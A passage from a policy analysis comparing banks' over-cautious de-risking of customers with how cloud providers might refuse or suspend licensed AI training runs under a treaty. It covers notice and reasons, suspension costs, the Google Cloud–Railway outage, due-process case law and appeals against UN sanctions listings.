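| Micronesia | −43.9% | 23 |
| Eastern Africa | −38.1% | 2,763 |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | 22,116 |
| North America | −19.4% | 8,709 |

CPMI counts a bank once for each pair of countries it handles payments between, and counts its branches separately, so these figures are not numbers of banks. If a global bank moved all its Pacific payments to a single branch, the total could fall without anybody losing service. The data don't record who ended a relationship or why. They also leave out banks that applied for an account and never got one. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) notes that correspondents had become less willing to take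 on new foreign banks.

No equally good public data series on correspondent banking covers the years after 2022. The CPMI had promised international regulators a yearly review until 2023, and it met that commitment with the data for 2022. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) still gives a fall of 60 per cent for the Pacific since 2011, twice the world average. *Engineering resilience* (2026), from the trade publication Trade Treasury Payments, reports that the global decline slowed in 2024 and 2025, which is plausible but rests on much thinner evidence.

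The evidence on other customers comes mainly from surveys. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) drew on answers from 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones. Three quarters of the large banks said they were cutting back their correspondent services, according to Devex's *How banks' de-risking can undermine development*. That is 15 banks at most, though they may have accounted for an enormous share of world banking.

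*FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, from the financial inclusion research group CGAP, lists refugees, asylum seekers, people on low incomes and non-profit organisations among those de-risking hits hardest. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network published a survey of 305 American non-profits working abroad. About two thirds had had trouble with their banks, most commonly delayed transfers and higher fees, but only about 6 per cent had lost an account. The charities were reporting their own experience, and some of the delays may have been justified. Still, counting only account closures would miss most of the trouble. A compute provider could likewise keep asking a laboratory questions until the chips reserved for it went to another customer, without ever formally refusing service.

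### Was it fear, risk or low profit?

If the model is right, low-margin customers should be refused most often, and to some extent they are. The Reserve Bank of Australia found that small local banks in the South Pacific had lost more correspondent banking relationships than international banks had. A small country brings in little revenue and gives a correspondent bank few chances to sell anything else.

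CPMI found that countries with a GDP below $10 billion and those between $10 billion and $100 billion both lost about 20 per cent of their correspondent banks on average. Countries between $100 billion and $1 trillion lost 22 per cent. Only the largest economies lost clearly less, at 12 per cent. Small size may matter less on its own than when a country also looks risky.

Some of the risk that banks saw in Pacific customers was real. Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, found that weak controls against money laundering contributed to the loss of correspondent banks and the closure of remitters' accounts. International banks also worried about Samoa's offshore finance industry and Vanuatu's sale of citizenship. A bank that examines such a customer and decides it cannot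 manage the risk is following the rules, even if the customer objects.

Low profit also explains some refusals. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking concluded that profit was the main factor in banks' decisions to refuse or drop customers, though compliance costs and worries about reputation and regulators affected profit. A survey of Arab banks, reported in Risk.net's *Risk, AML fears hitting Arab correspondent banking*, also found causes beyond money-laundering rules.

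Low profit and fear of penalties can both explain the same refusal. In the first example, the provider refused because its $2 million margin could not cover an expected penalty of $2.5 million. It would have accepted the customer if the margin had been $3 million or the expected penalty $1 million. Since either change would have reversed the decision, there is no good way to say which factor caused it, and it is more useful to ask which one a government could change.

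Large fines, higher compliance costs and the retreat from unprofitable business after the 2008 financial crisis all came at around the same time, so researchers also have trouble measuring how much each contributed to banks dropping customers. The banks' own explanations are of limited help, because a bank that wants lighter regulation has a reason to blame regulation, and one that has just dropped a charity may prefer to cite crime rather than profit.

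The damage, at least to whole economies, was smaller than one would expect from the falling totals. *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean*, another IMF paper, found that the effect there was limited because banks had several correspondents or replaced those they lost, though they paid substantially more for the service. Fiji lost 66 per cent of its relationships by the SWIFT count but did not seem to be under great pressure, partly because large foreign banks dominate its market. Tonga fared worse, and two of its small banks lost their US dollar accounts.

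### What governments did about it

Regulators first tried to persuade banks to stop what the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) called, in October 2014, the "wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". FATF (2014) explained that its anti-money-laundering standards required banks to end relationships only case by case, where they could not mitigate the risk. It added that it did not expect "zero failure", and that the recent large penalties had been for extreme cases of banks deliberately breaking the law, sometimes for more than a decade.

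In the model's terms, the Task Force was telling banks that they had overestimated *q* × *F*. It doesn't seem to have convinced them. In 2017, three years after the statement, the number of correspondents fell faster than in 2014 in all seven of the regions that CPMI tracks. The fall might have been worse without the statement, but banks had some reason to doubt the Task Force, because their national regulators would set the fines. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Barclays £39.3 million for poor handling of the risks from a single corporate customer, without accusing the bank of deliberately breaking the law.

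The Task Force also had its own reason to object, because customers who lose their accounts may move their money through channels that no regulator can see. The Reserve Bank of Australia mentions reports of remitters carrying cash to the Pacific. An AI treaty would run the same risk if over-cautious hyperscalers drove licensed laboratories to data centres in countries that had not joined.

In February 2025 the Task Force replaced the word "commensurate" in its standards with "proportionate", defined as matching the level of risk and effectively reducing it (FATF, 2025). National supervisors must now consider what a bank already does to reduce its risks, so that a partial understanding does not lead to over-compliance. Countries could previously choose whether to allow simpler checks on low-risk customers, but must now "allow and encourage" such checks. *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025),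 from the Task Force's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, explains that guidance or outreach can count as encouragement and that countries need not write it into law.

Guidance followed in June 2025, and CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* highlights its advice that the less burdensome of two workable measures is usually more appropriate. The Task Force also adopted a procedure that charities had long requested for raising the unintended consequences of its country reviews, according to Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025). It is too early to say whether any of this has kept accounts open, and it will be hard to tell because the CPMI series has been discontinued.

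The US Treasury's 2023 strategy also relied mostly on persuasion. It recommended that supervision be more consistent and that banks give charities and money transfer firms longer notice before closing their accounts, but it gave nobody a right to an account.

President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, told regulators to identify banks that had refused customers because of their politics, their religion or lawful business activities that the bank disapproved of, and to penalise those banks where appropriate. It also told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a supervisory concern, which removes one reason for banks to refuse customers. That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that the nine largest had restricted or applied extra scrutiny to whole lawful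 industries between 2020 and 2023, including oil and gas, firearms and tobacco.

The order creates something like the penalty *W*, but only for refusals based on certain motives. A bank can still drop a remitter because the account earns too little to justify the checks. This is the most common explanation and the one that would matter most to a small laboratory. A rule against bad motives also encourages firms to claim more acceptable ones.

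European law gives customers more protection. Under a 2014 directive, anyone legally resident in the European Union, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, can open a basic payment account. The bank must decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and must generally give its reasons for a refusal in writing. It can close the account only on listed grounds. However, it must refuse to open an account if doing so would break money-laundering law. The right covers only consumers, but some countries also protect companies. In France, a company refused an account can ask the central bank to designate a bank that must provide one.

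A 2015 directive covers firms whose position is closer to that of a licensed laboratory. It requires banks to give licensed payment firms access to accounts on an objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate basis, and to explain any refusal to the regulator. Such a rule might have helped Dahabshiil in 2013. But neither directive has ended de-risking. The European Banking Authority found in 2022 that banks were still shutting out payment firms, charities and asylum seekers, in some cases as whole categories.

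Other governments have tried to make service more attractive to providers or to buy a substitute. The OECD's *Safeguarding financial access in the Pacific by engaging Australian banks* describes public guarantees as a fairly low-risk way to keep private banks involved. The World Bank is financing a $68 million project for seven Pacific countries that would hire a stand-in correspondent bank. A local bank could use it only if it had lost a correspondent in a major currency, or suffered something similar, and met agreed compliance standards. The project took effect in April 2025, but negotiations with possible providers were still under way at the end of the year, and the target for signing a contract was June 2026, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A wait of about 14 months would be too long for a laboratory whose chips are reserved for 90 days.

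### How AI training differs from banking

Barclays and its sister companies have about 48 million customers (FCA, 2025) and cannot investigate each one thoroughly. A remitter multiplies the work because it sends money for thousands of people whom the bank never meets. A hyperscaler would have a handful of frontier training customers, each with one large project that the licensing authority had already examined, so it could read each customer's whole file.

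The margins are also larger. A provider that earned 20 per cent on a $60 million run would make $12 million, so a $300,000 investigation would be a minor expense. With a penalty of $500 million, it could tolerate a 2.4 per cent chance of a breach, six times as much as in the first example. We should therefore expect less over-compliance towards frontier laboratories than banks have shown towards remitters.

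That holds only if the penalty stays the same. Under Microsoft's proposal, data centres would themselves need a licence. If losing it would cost a hyperscaler $20 billion, the same customer would be acceptable only if the chance of a breach were below 0.06 per cent, or about 1 in 1,700. A treaty with penalties large enough to deter Microsoft might easily lead firms to refuse entitled customers whom they would otherwise accept for their large margins.

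Cloud customers also have fewer alternatives than bank customers. A 2023 post on the technology blog Interconnected contrasts more than 4,000 American banks with "literally only a handful" of cloud companies that matter for AI. Dahabshiil could not find another bank even in a much more crowded market. Caribbean banks that lost a correspondent could often find another at a higher price, but a laboratory refused by a cloud firm might not find another provider at any price.

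A treaty could protect cloud providers from penalties more easily than money-laundering law can protect banks, because providers could check a public register of licensed training runs, while banks have no register showing which of a remitter's transfers are clean. If the treaty promised not to punish a provider that had checked the register and stopped when told to, the expected penalty for serving a licensed customer (*q* × *F*) would be close to zero, and providers could no longer credibly cite fear of penalties as a reason for refusing one. The remaining refusals would probably be few enough for the licensing authority to read the file on each, which no banking supervisor could do for closed accounts.

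## Notice, reasons and stopping a job before a hearing

Unless the customer knew enough about a refusal to answer it, the licensing authority would get only the provider's account, even if it read the file on every refusal. Suppose a provider turns the laboratory away because its screening software has matched a board member's name to a sanctions list. If the provider tells the laboratory which name matched which entry, the laboratory can send a passport showing a different date of birth, and the provider can fix the mistake that afternoon. A laboratory told only that its application was unsuccessful may spend weeks proving that its licence is valid, even though the licence had nothing to do with the refusal.

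*Notice* means telling the customer what the provider has decided, or is about to decide, and when the decision takes effect. It gives the customer time to prepare an appeal, save its work or look for another provider. *Reasons* are the facts and the rule behind the decision. They help the customer and any later reviewer find errors. They also restrain the provider, which must commit to a ground that others can check and cannot easily swap it for a better one later. The *right to answer* is a chance to present evidence and arguments to someone who can still change the decision. It corrects errors the provider could not have found alone, because the customer knows things that are not in the file.

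Notice, reasons and a hearing each give a customer little protection on their own. A customer who gets 90 days' notice but no reasons, for example, has plenty of time to reply but doesn't know what to reply to.

### Refusing a run and suspending one

When a provider refuses a run that has not started, the public is safe while the parties dispute the refusal. The provider can therefore refuse before any hearing and send its reasons with the refusal. The customer mainly loses time, so it needs a quick resolution more than advance notice.

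Suspending a running job is harder. The customer has already spent a great deal, its half-trained model is on the provider's disks, and it may be paying for idle chips. But if the run is unlicensed, every hour brings it closer to completion. This is the only case in which someone has to choose whether to stop the job before or after the customer has answered.

Cloud contracts already allow both warning a customer first and stopping at once. Under its standard terms, Google Cloud asks a customer who violates its usage policy to correct the problem, and may suspend the service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. It can also suspend immediately in some cases, such as when it reasonably believes the law requires it. It will then explain why if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it. The customer agreement for Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), allows suspension "immediately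 upon notice", so the notice and the suspension can arrive together. Either company could probably treat an expired licence as a legal ground for suspending immediately.

### Why providers keep their reasons to themselves

The law requires some of this secrecy. A bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering generally may not tell the customer, who could then move the money or destroy evidence. Lawyers call telling the customer *tipping off*. An AI treaty would probably include a similar ban, since Egan and Heim want providers to report high-risk customers to the government.

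A government may also order a refusal based on classified evidence. If the provider never sees that evidence, the only reason it can give is the order itself.

Secret risk scores are harder to defend, because the secrecy protects a screening company's business without improving public safety. A provider might buy a score from a company that treats its formula as a trade secret, so the employee who rejects the laboratory would see only that it scored 83 out of 100. The provider could at least demand the main factors behind each score and pass them on to the laboratory.

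Finally, an explanation could reveal how the provider spots disguised training runs, perhaps from the pattern of traffic between chips.

Hardly any of this applies to a missing or expired licence. The register is open to providers and probably to the public, so disclosing a search of it reveals no detection method. A customer that never applied for a licence already knows it has none, but one whose licence a clerk forgot to renew needs to be told. The provider can give the licence number it searched for, the time of the search and the result. If the authority has withdrawn the licence on classified grounds, the provider can still report the withdrawal and leave the authority to defend it.

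For other refusals, a summary would often be enough. A provider that thinks a run has exceeded its licence can disclose its estimate of the total operations without describing how it measures the hardware. If it suspects that two jobs are one run, it can name the jobs without revealing why it linked them. Where the evidence is classified, the laboratory might be told only that the government believes a certain minority investor is acting for a foreign intelligence service. The laboratory could then explain who the investor is or buy out the stake. Sometimes even a summary would expose an informant, and then only a reviewer who can see the evidence could test it. UN sanctions lists have raised the same problem.

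If providers always give reasons for a licence failure but say nothing when they suspect a crime, a suspect can infer the suspicion from the silence. A provider could send everyone the same holding message for the first day or two and give reasons after that, so honest customers would wait only a little longer for an explanation. Withholding reasons from everybody indefinitely would protect investigations better, but it seems excessive when most failures are clerical errors and only a few raise suspicion.

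### Britain's rule on closing accounts

Britain has recently tried to write these distinctions into law for bank customers. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 28 April 2026. A bank or other payment firm that wants to end an open-ended contract must now give at least 90 days' notice, where the old minimum was two months. The notice must explain the decision in a way that is "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand it, and must say how to complain. (The EU's Digital Services Act similarly makes online platforms give users a statement of reasons.)

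The new rule covers only contracts made on or after that date. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says longer notice and fuller reasons should make it easier for customers to challenge a decision or find another provider. It estimates that the rule will cost the payments industry £76.1 million over ten years, mostly for updating policies and systems.

The exceptions are wide. A firm can close an account with no notice at all if:

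- it cannot complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the account and a serious crime
- it reasonably believes that the customer used the account in connection with an offence while supplying goods or services to somebody else
- a regulator or minister orders the closure, or immigration law requires it

A firm must still give reasons to a customer who harasses its staff or who got the account by giving false information, but it need not give the 90 days' notice. If another legal duty, such as a ban on tipping off, conflicts with the rule, that duty prevails "to the extent of the conflict". A firm that can lawfully give part of an explanation must therefore give that part, unless one of the full exceptions applies.

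The first draft would have required a firm to *believe* there was a serious crime. Firms objected that this was too hard to meet, and HM Treasury lowered the test to reasonable grounds for suspicion. That was probably necessary, because a bank often has to act before it is sure. But a customer who is wrongly suspected, and so most needs the reasons, may not get any. That customer also cannot tell whether the bank used an exception or ignored the rule.

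The rule would do little for the 60-person laboratory even if it were dealing with a bank. A bank could require customers other than consumers, charities and very small businesses to waive these protections as a condition of opening an account. The rule on reasons for *refusing* an account covers only basic accounts for consumers.

A treaty could adopt the duty to give specific reasons almost unchanged, but not the notice period, because an unlicensed customer with 90 days' warning could finish a 90-day run. The rule also excludes fixed-term contracts, which would normally include a reservation of chips for a single run. A version for compute providers would have to cover suspensions during a fixed term, with notice of hours or a few days.

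### Google Cloud and Railway

In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses, without warning. Railway had more than three million users and, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), was reportedly spending an eight-figure sum with Google each year.

Late on 19 May an automated Google system suspended Railway's main account. *Incident Report*, by Railway engineers Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), describes what followed. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29. By then the suspension had stopped all of Railway's machines at Google and cut them off from their disks. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30, and Railway did not consider the outage over until after 06:00.

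The damage also spread to some customers' software that Railway ran on its own hardware and on Amazon's. Those machines never stopped, but they relied on a routing service hosted at Google to direct internet traffic. When their stored copies of the routes expired, the software became unreachable. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for that design and say Railway is changing it.

Railway's users had no contract with Google and no way to appeal to it. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that they could not reach their database backups while Railway's dashboard was down. One business made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud the same day.

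The companies' accounts differ on whether there was a warning. Railway says Google contacted no customers individually before an action that hit many accounts. TechRadar learned that Google had seen a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had previously warned affected users. Google may have sent general warnings that never reached anyone at Railway who could act on them. It had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ wrote about it. Google's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately for unauthorised mining, without 24 hours' warning. That clause depends on the customer actually mining, and the automated system apparently got this wrong.

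Google reversed the suspension within minutes of Railway's complaint, faster than any court or regulator could have managed, but Railway's customers still lost service for most of a night. Calling a client of that size before suspending it would have taken less time than the ticket did. A provider enforcing a treaty would have even less excuse for not calling first, because it would have only a handful of frontier customers. It should also suspend only the training job, because a laboratory may well run its website, its payroll and its paying customers' services on the same account.

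### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

To decide how much procedure must come before a harmful decision, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court judgment reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability was over. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency disagreed and his benefits stopped. Eldridge sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing beforehand. He won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court.

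The Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra procedure would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. It treated Eldridge's case differently because disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so losing them temporarily would probably cause less hardship. It also thought a hearing would add little to routine medical reports, and that holding one for everyone who asked would be expensive.

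*Mathews* gives limited support to officials who want to act first and explain later. Before his benefits stopped, Eldridge received notice, a statement of reasons, access to his file and a chance to reply in writing. The Court held only that the oral hearing could wait until afterwards. A hyperscaler that suspends a run by automatic email offers none of the protections Eldridge received beforehand.

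The US Constitution would clearly bind an American licensing authority that suspended a licence, but it may not bind a private hyperscaler. In an earlier case about driving licences, the US Supreme Court required some inquiry into the driver's probable fault before suspension, though much less than a full trial. States drafting a treaty can also use the Court's three due process factors, though the Constitution does not require them to.

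### What a halted run costs

Take a run on 20,000 accelerators, rented at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. The cluster costs $50,000 an hour, or $1.2 million a day. If the provider halts the run for 21 days while somebody reviews the case, the idle time costs

20,000 × $2.50 × 24 × 21 = $25.2 million

That is nearly a quarter of the $108 million that a 90-day run would cost, and it excludes salaries and any loss of investors who give up waiting.

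So the private interest is large. A big developer could absorb the loss, but a laboratory of 60 people might run out of money before the review ended. In that one respect, it is more like the welfare claimants in *Goldberg* than like Eldridge. Eldridge could also expect back pay if he won, whereas a standard cloud contract excludes most of what the laboratory would lose. Under the AWS agreement, the customer owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period, but AWS may choose not to bill for that period unless it reinstates the account. A customer that is cleared could therefore owe fees that it would not have owed if AWS had closed its account permanently.

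The risk of error depends on the ground for the suspension. A register check seldom goes wrong, and when it does, a telephone call to the authority will usually put it right. If, for illustration, one licence suspension in ten is a mistake and each mistake idles the cluster for 21 days, the average loss per suspension is $2.52 million. If the provider could catch nine in ten of these mistakes by spending an hour checking with the authority, the average loss would fall by about $2.27 million. A formal hearing would add little to that saving. But an hour on the telephone may not settle a dispute about whether two jobs form a single run, because the laboratory's engineers know things that the provider can't see.

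On the public side, the administrative burden that worried the Court in *Mathews* hardly matters, since there would be so few frontier runs. The main drawback of more procedure is that an unlicensed customer can keep training while it lasts. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, as assumed earlier, this cluster performs about 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in an hour, less than a thousandth of the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

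The provider could respond to a licence problem in several ways. One depends on *checkpoints*, copies of a model's state that developers save during training so they can resume from them. The table assumes the laboratory saves one every three hours.

| Response | Cost of idle chips if the provider was wrong | Extra training if the provider was right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once and decide after 21 days | $25.2 million | None |
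| Allow three days to cure the fault, then stop | None, if the customer cures it in time | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| Pause at the next checkpoint and decide within three days | $3.6 million | Up to 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations |

A cure period works best for faults the customer can fix, such as an expired licence for a run the authority has already approved. Three days of extra training amounts to about 4 per cent of the threshold. That matters little in the first month, but it could be enough to finish a run that is nearly done. Google's 24-hour cure period would be too short if the licence lapsed on a Friday and the authority closed for the weekend.

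A pause is better when the provider suspects something that the customer can't cure, or when nobody has ever examined the run. Waiting for a checkpoint saves at most three hours of work, worth about $150,000. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the faster decision, so treaty drafters who want to protect customers should worry more about how soon somebody has to rule on the stop than about how the provider carries it out.

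The pause also works only if the data survive. Halfway through the run, the saved model represents $54 million of computing, and deleting it would make a temporary measure final. Under its *Project suspension guidelines*, Google Cloud emails the customer a way to appeal and marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months, which is ample time. AWS normally keeps a former customer's data for 30 days, but does not promise to do so when it ends the contract for cause or to comply with the law. Providers also lose data by accident. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). A fund can keep copies elsewhere, but a treaty might forbid a suspected laboratory from taking its model elsewhere. The provider would then have to keep a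 locked copy that the customer could not remove and the provider could not delete.

### The case for stopping first

The best argument for stopping a run before hearing the customer is that money can, at least in principle, compensate a laboratory for a wrongful halt, but nothing can undo the release of a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. If letting a suspicious run continue for three days carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 million, about four times the average loss from stopping in the example above. American law has long accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

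Warning the customer can give it time to evade enforcement. A developer that learns on Monday that its run will stop on Thursday has three days to copy the half-trained model to a data centre in a country outside the treaty. The provider could block large downloads during the notice period, but if it doubts that the block would hold, it has good reason to pause the job before warning the customer.

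The arithmetic is weaker than it looks because nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected harm falls to $10,000, less than the cost of 15 minutes of idle time. If the imagined catastrophe is large enough, almost any suspicion will justify almost any halt, so the provider should need some evidence about this particular run. A lapsed licence is weak evidence of danger when the authority has already examined the plans, and a large run that nobody has examined is a much better reason to stop. The provider should also consider how much danger is added by letting the run continue until a hearing, which is small in the first week of training and much greater near the end. Even at its strongest, the argument justifies a pause but not a three-week review.

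In 2026 American courts considered how far urgency can excuse a lack of warning, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

One of the statutes in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War normally requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but allows the department to delay both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel rejected the company's due process claim because the department had promptly sent notice and reasons and then given it a fair opportunity to contest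 the decision. A month earlier, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a trial judge had reached the opposite result on a designation under another statute, finding a serious risk of error and no urgency that justified skipping the procedure. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case.

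The California judge noted that the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after declaring it a danger, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. A reviewer under an AI treaty could look for similar evidence. If a provider stops a run because it cannot safely wait an hour for the customer's answer, but then leaves that answer unread for two weeks, it probably could have waited before stopping the run.

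## Appeals against the authority that issues the licence or the list

A customer's answer helps only if it reaches someone who can correct the mistake, and that is not always the provider. A *register error* is a mistake in the public record, such as a register that shows no valid licence for a laboratory that ought to have one, or a blacklist that names someone who should not be on it. An *application error* is a mistake by a firm that consulted a correct record, such as confusing a board member with a namesake under sanctions.

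A cloud firm can correct a mistake in how it applied the register without involving the licensing authority. If the register itself is wrong, the laboratory has to appeal to the authority, because the firm's employees would find the same entry on review and would break the law by ignoring it.

Firms sometimes make mistakes because a blacklist entry is badly written. If the entry gives a common name without a date of birth, firms will match it to people the authority did not mean to list. Each firm can clear its own customer, but only the authority can add the date of birth to the entry and so stop the false matches.

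Clerical errors in the register are easy to correct, but entries the authority intended are harder to change. Suppose the authority withdraws the 60-person laboratory's licence because a member state has told it, in confidence, that a board member works for a foreign army. All three hyperscalers now refuse the laboratory, as the register requires. The laboratory says the information is false. People on the United Nations' terrorism list, which banks all over the world enforce, have made similar complaints for more than two decades.

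### How a name reached the UN list

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and later extended them to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. A committee of all 15 Council members keeps the list. A government proposes a name, often based on intelligence it shares only in part, and the name goes on the list if no other member objects in time. In the early years members had 48 hours to object, and nobody consulted the person concerned. The committee still adds names, including that of one man in March 2026, who became subject to an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026).

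The Council's decisions bind states, which then pass laws that bind banks. The European Union copied the names into an annex to a regulation. A bank had to search its customers for each name, freeze whatever that person owned and provide no further money, although national officials could release some funds for food, rent or legal fees. The bank never saw the evidence and had little reason to ask for it, since the regulation protected a bank that froze an account in good faith unless it had been negligent. The check was ministerial, requiring judgement only to tell a listed person from someone with the same name.

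### Kadi's two cases

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets there two days later. Nobody had told him what the evidence was. He denied any link to terrorism and sued the EU institutions. The lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it could review a measure the Security Council had required only for breaches of the most basic rules of international law.

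The EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2008. It reviewed the EU regulation implementing the Security Council's resolution, without claiming power over the resolution itself, and held that the regulation had to respect fundamental rights like any other EU law. Kadi had received no reasons for the freeze, so he could not defend himself and no court could properly review his case. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze his assets before giving reasons, because a warning would have let him move his money. They annulled the freeze but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

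The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons obtained from the UN committee, read his reply and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held that when a listed person disputes the reasons, the EU must be able to support at least one of them with evidence. The EU may show secret material to the judges alone, who decide whether the secrecy is justified and how far they can rely on material that the person has not seen. If the EU produces no evidence, the judges must decide without it. The Commission lost because, although most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough to answer, it had no evidence for them beyond the summary.

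Much like a bank, the Commission had only been able to repeat what was on the list. Since 2013, an EU institution that copies an international listing into law has had to obtain enough material to defend the listing in court. Kadi gained little from the final judgment, because the UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

### Nada and Al-Dulimi

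Switzerland is not in the EU but is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and two men took it to the European Court of Human Rights over UN lists.

Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the UN's terrorism list, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres in Switzerland. Because the sanctions included a travel ban, Switzerland stopped letting him cross its territory, and for about six years he could not leave the enclave, even to see his doctors. Swiss prosecutors investigated him and closed the case in 2005 for lack of evidence. The Swiss government told the UN committee this only in 2009, the year the committee took him off the list.

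In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life and had given him no effective remedy. Switzerland argued that the UN Security Council had left it no choice, but the court held that Switzerland had some freedom, however limited, in how it applied the ban and should have used it to suit Nada's situation. Under the judgment, a state must use whatever discretion a binding decision leaves it. A state in the AI treaty could face similar criticism if its own inspectors cleared a laboratory and it took four years to inform the licensing authority.

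*Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned a different list, of people and companies linked to Saddam Hussein's government. The Security Council had ordered states to freeze their assets and transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. The UN committee for Iraq believed that Khalaf Al-Dulimi had managed money for Iraqi intelligence, and in 2004 it listed him and a Panamanian company he ran. When Switzerland moved to confiscate their assets, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looked for application errors by checking that their names were on the list and that the assets belonged to them. It refused to examine whether they should have been on the list, which would have been a register error if they should not.

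In *Al-Dulimi*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had denied the applicants a fair hearing because they had no real chance to put evidence before a Swiss judge. Unless a Security Council resolution clearly and explicitly rules out review by courts, a state must read it as allowing its courts to check that a listing is not arbitrary. This standard is lower than in *Kadi*, since the judge looks only for arbitrariness, but it applies in countries well beyond the EU.

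In 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down part of the order that applied the UN terrorism list, because it denied people an effective remedy in court and ministers had made it without clear authority from Parliament.

### From a mailbox to an Ombudsperson

Governments as well as courts were putting pressure on the Security Council. According to *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures*, a group of like-minded states had been pressing for fairer procedures since 2005.

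In December 2006 the Council created the Focal Point for De-listing, an office that listed people could write to directly instead of going through a government. It passed their requests to the governments concerned, but it could not investigate or make recommendations. A request failed if no member of the committee supported it.

The office of the Ombudsperson, created in December 2009, could do much more. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, gathered information from governments, talked to the petitioner and reported to the committee. But the committee still had to agree unanimously to remove a name, so one government could keep somebody listed.

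In June 2011 the Security Council reversed that default. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it. A single member can also ask to refer the question to the Council, where the permanent members have a veto. As far as the public record shows, over the next decade the committee never overruled such a recommendation and no member took one to the Council.

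On the same day, the Council moved the Taliban names to a separate list (UN Security Council, 2024). The Ombudsperson has no authority over that list.

### Fourteen months for a decision

By 28 March 2025 the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had decided 105 cases that completed the process, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, it had removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

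The success rate has fallen sharply. By February 2018 the committee had granted 57 petitions and refused 17, a success rate of 77 per cent (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). Of the 31 cases decided after that, it granted 15, or 48 per cent. Perhaps the people with the strongest cases applied first, and some later petitions came from people who had already lost once. The reviewers may also have become stricter. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

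The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so a former member of Al-Qaida who has truly left can succeed even if the original listing was right. The 72 removals are therefore not a count of the committee's mistakes. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) states that the process is not a review of the initial decision. It also acknowledges that a petitioner "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing".

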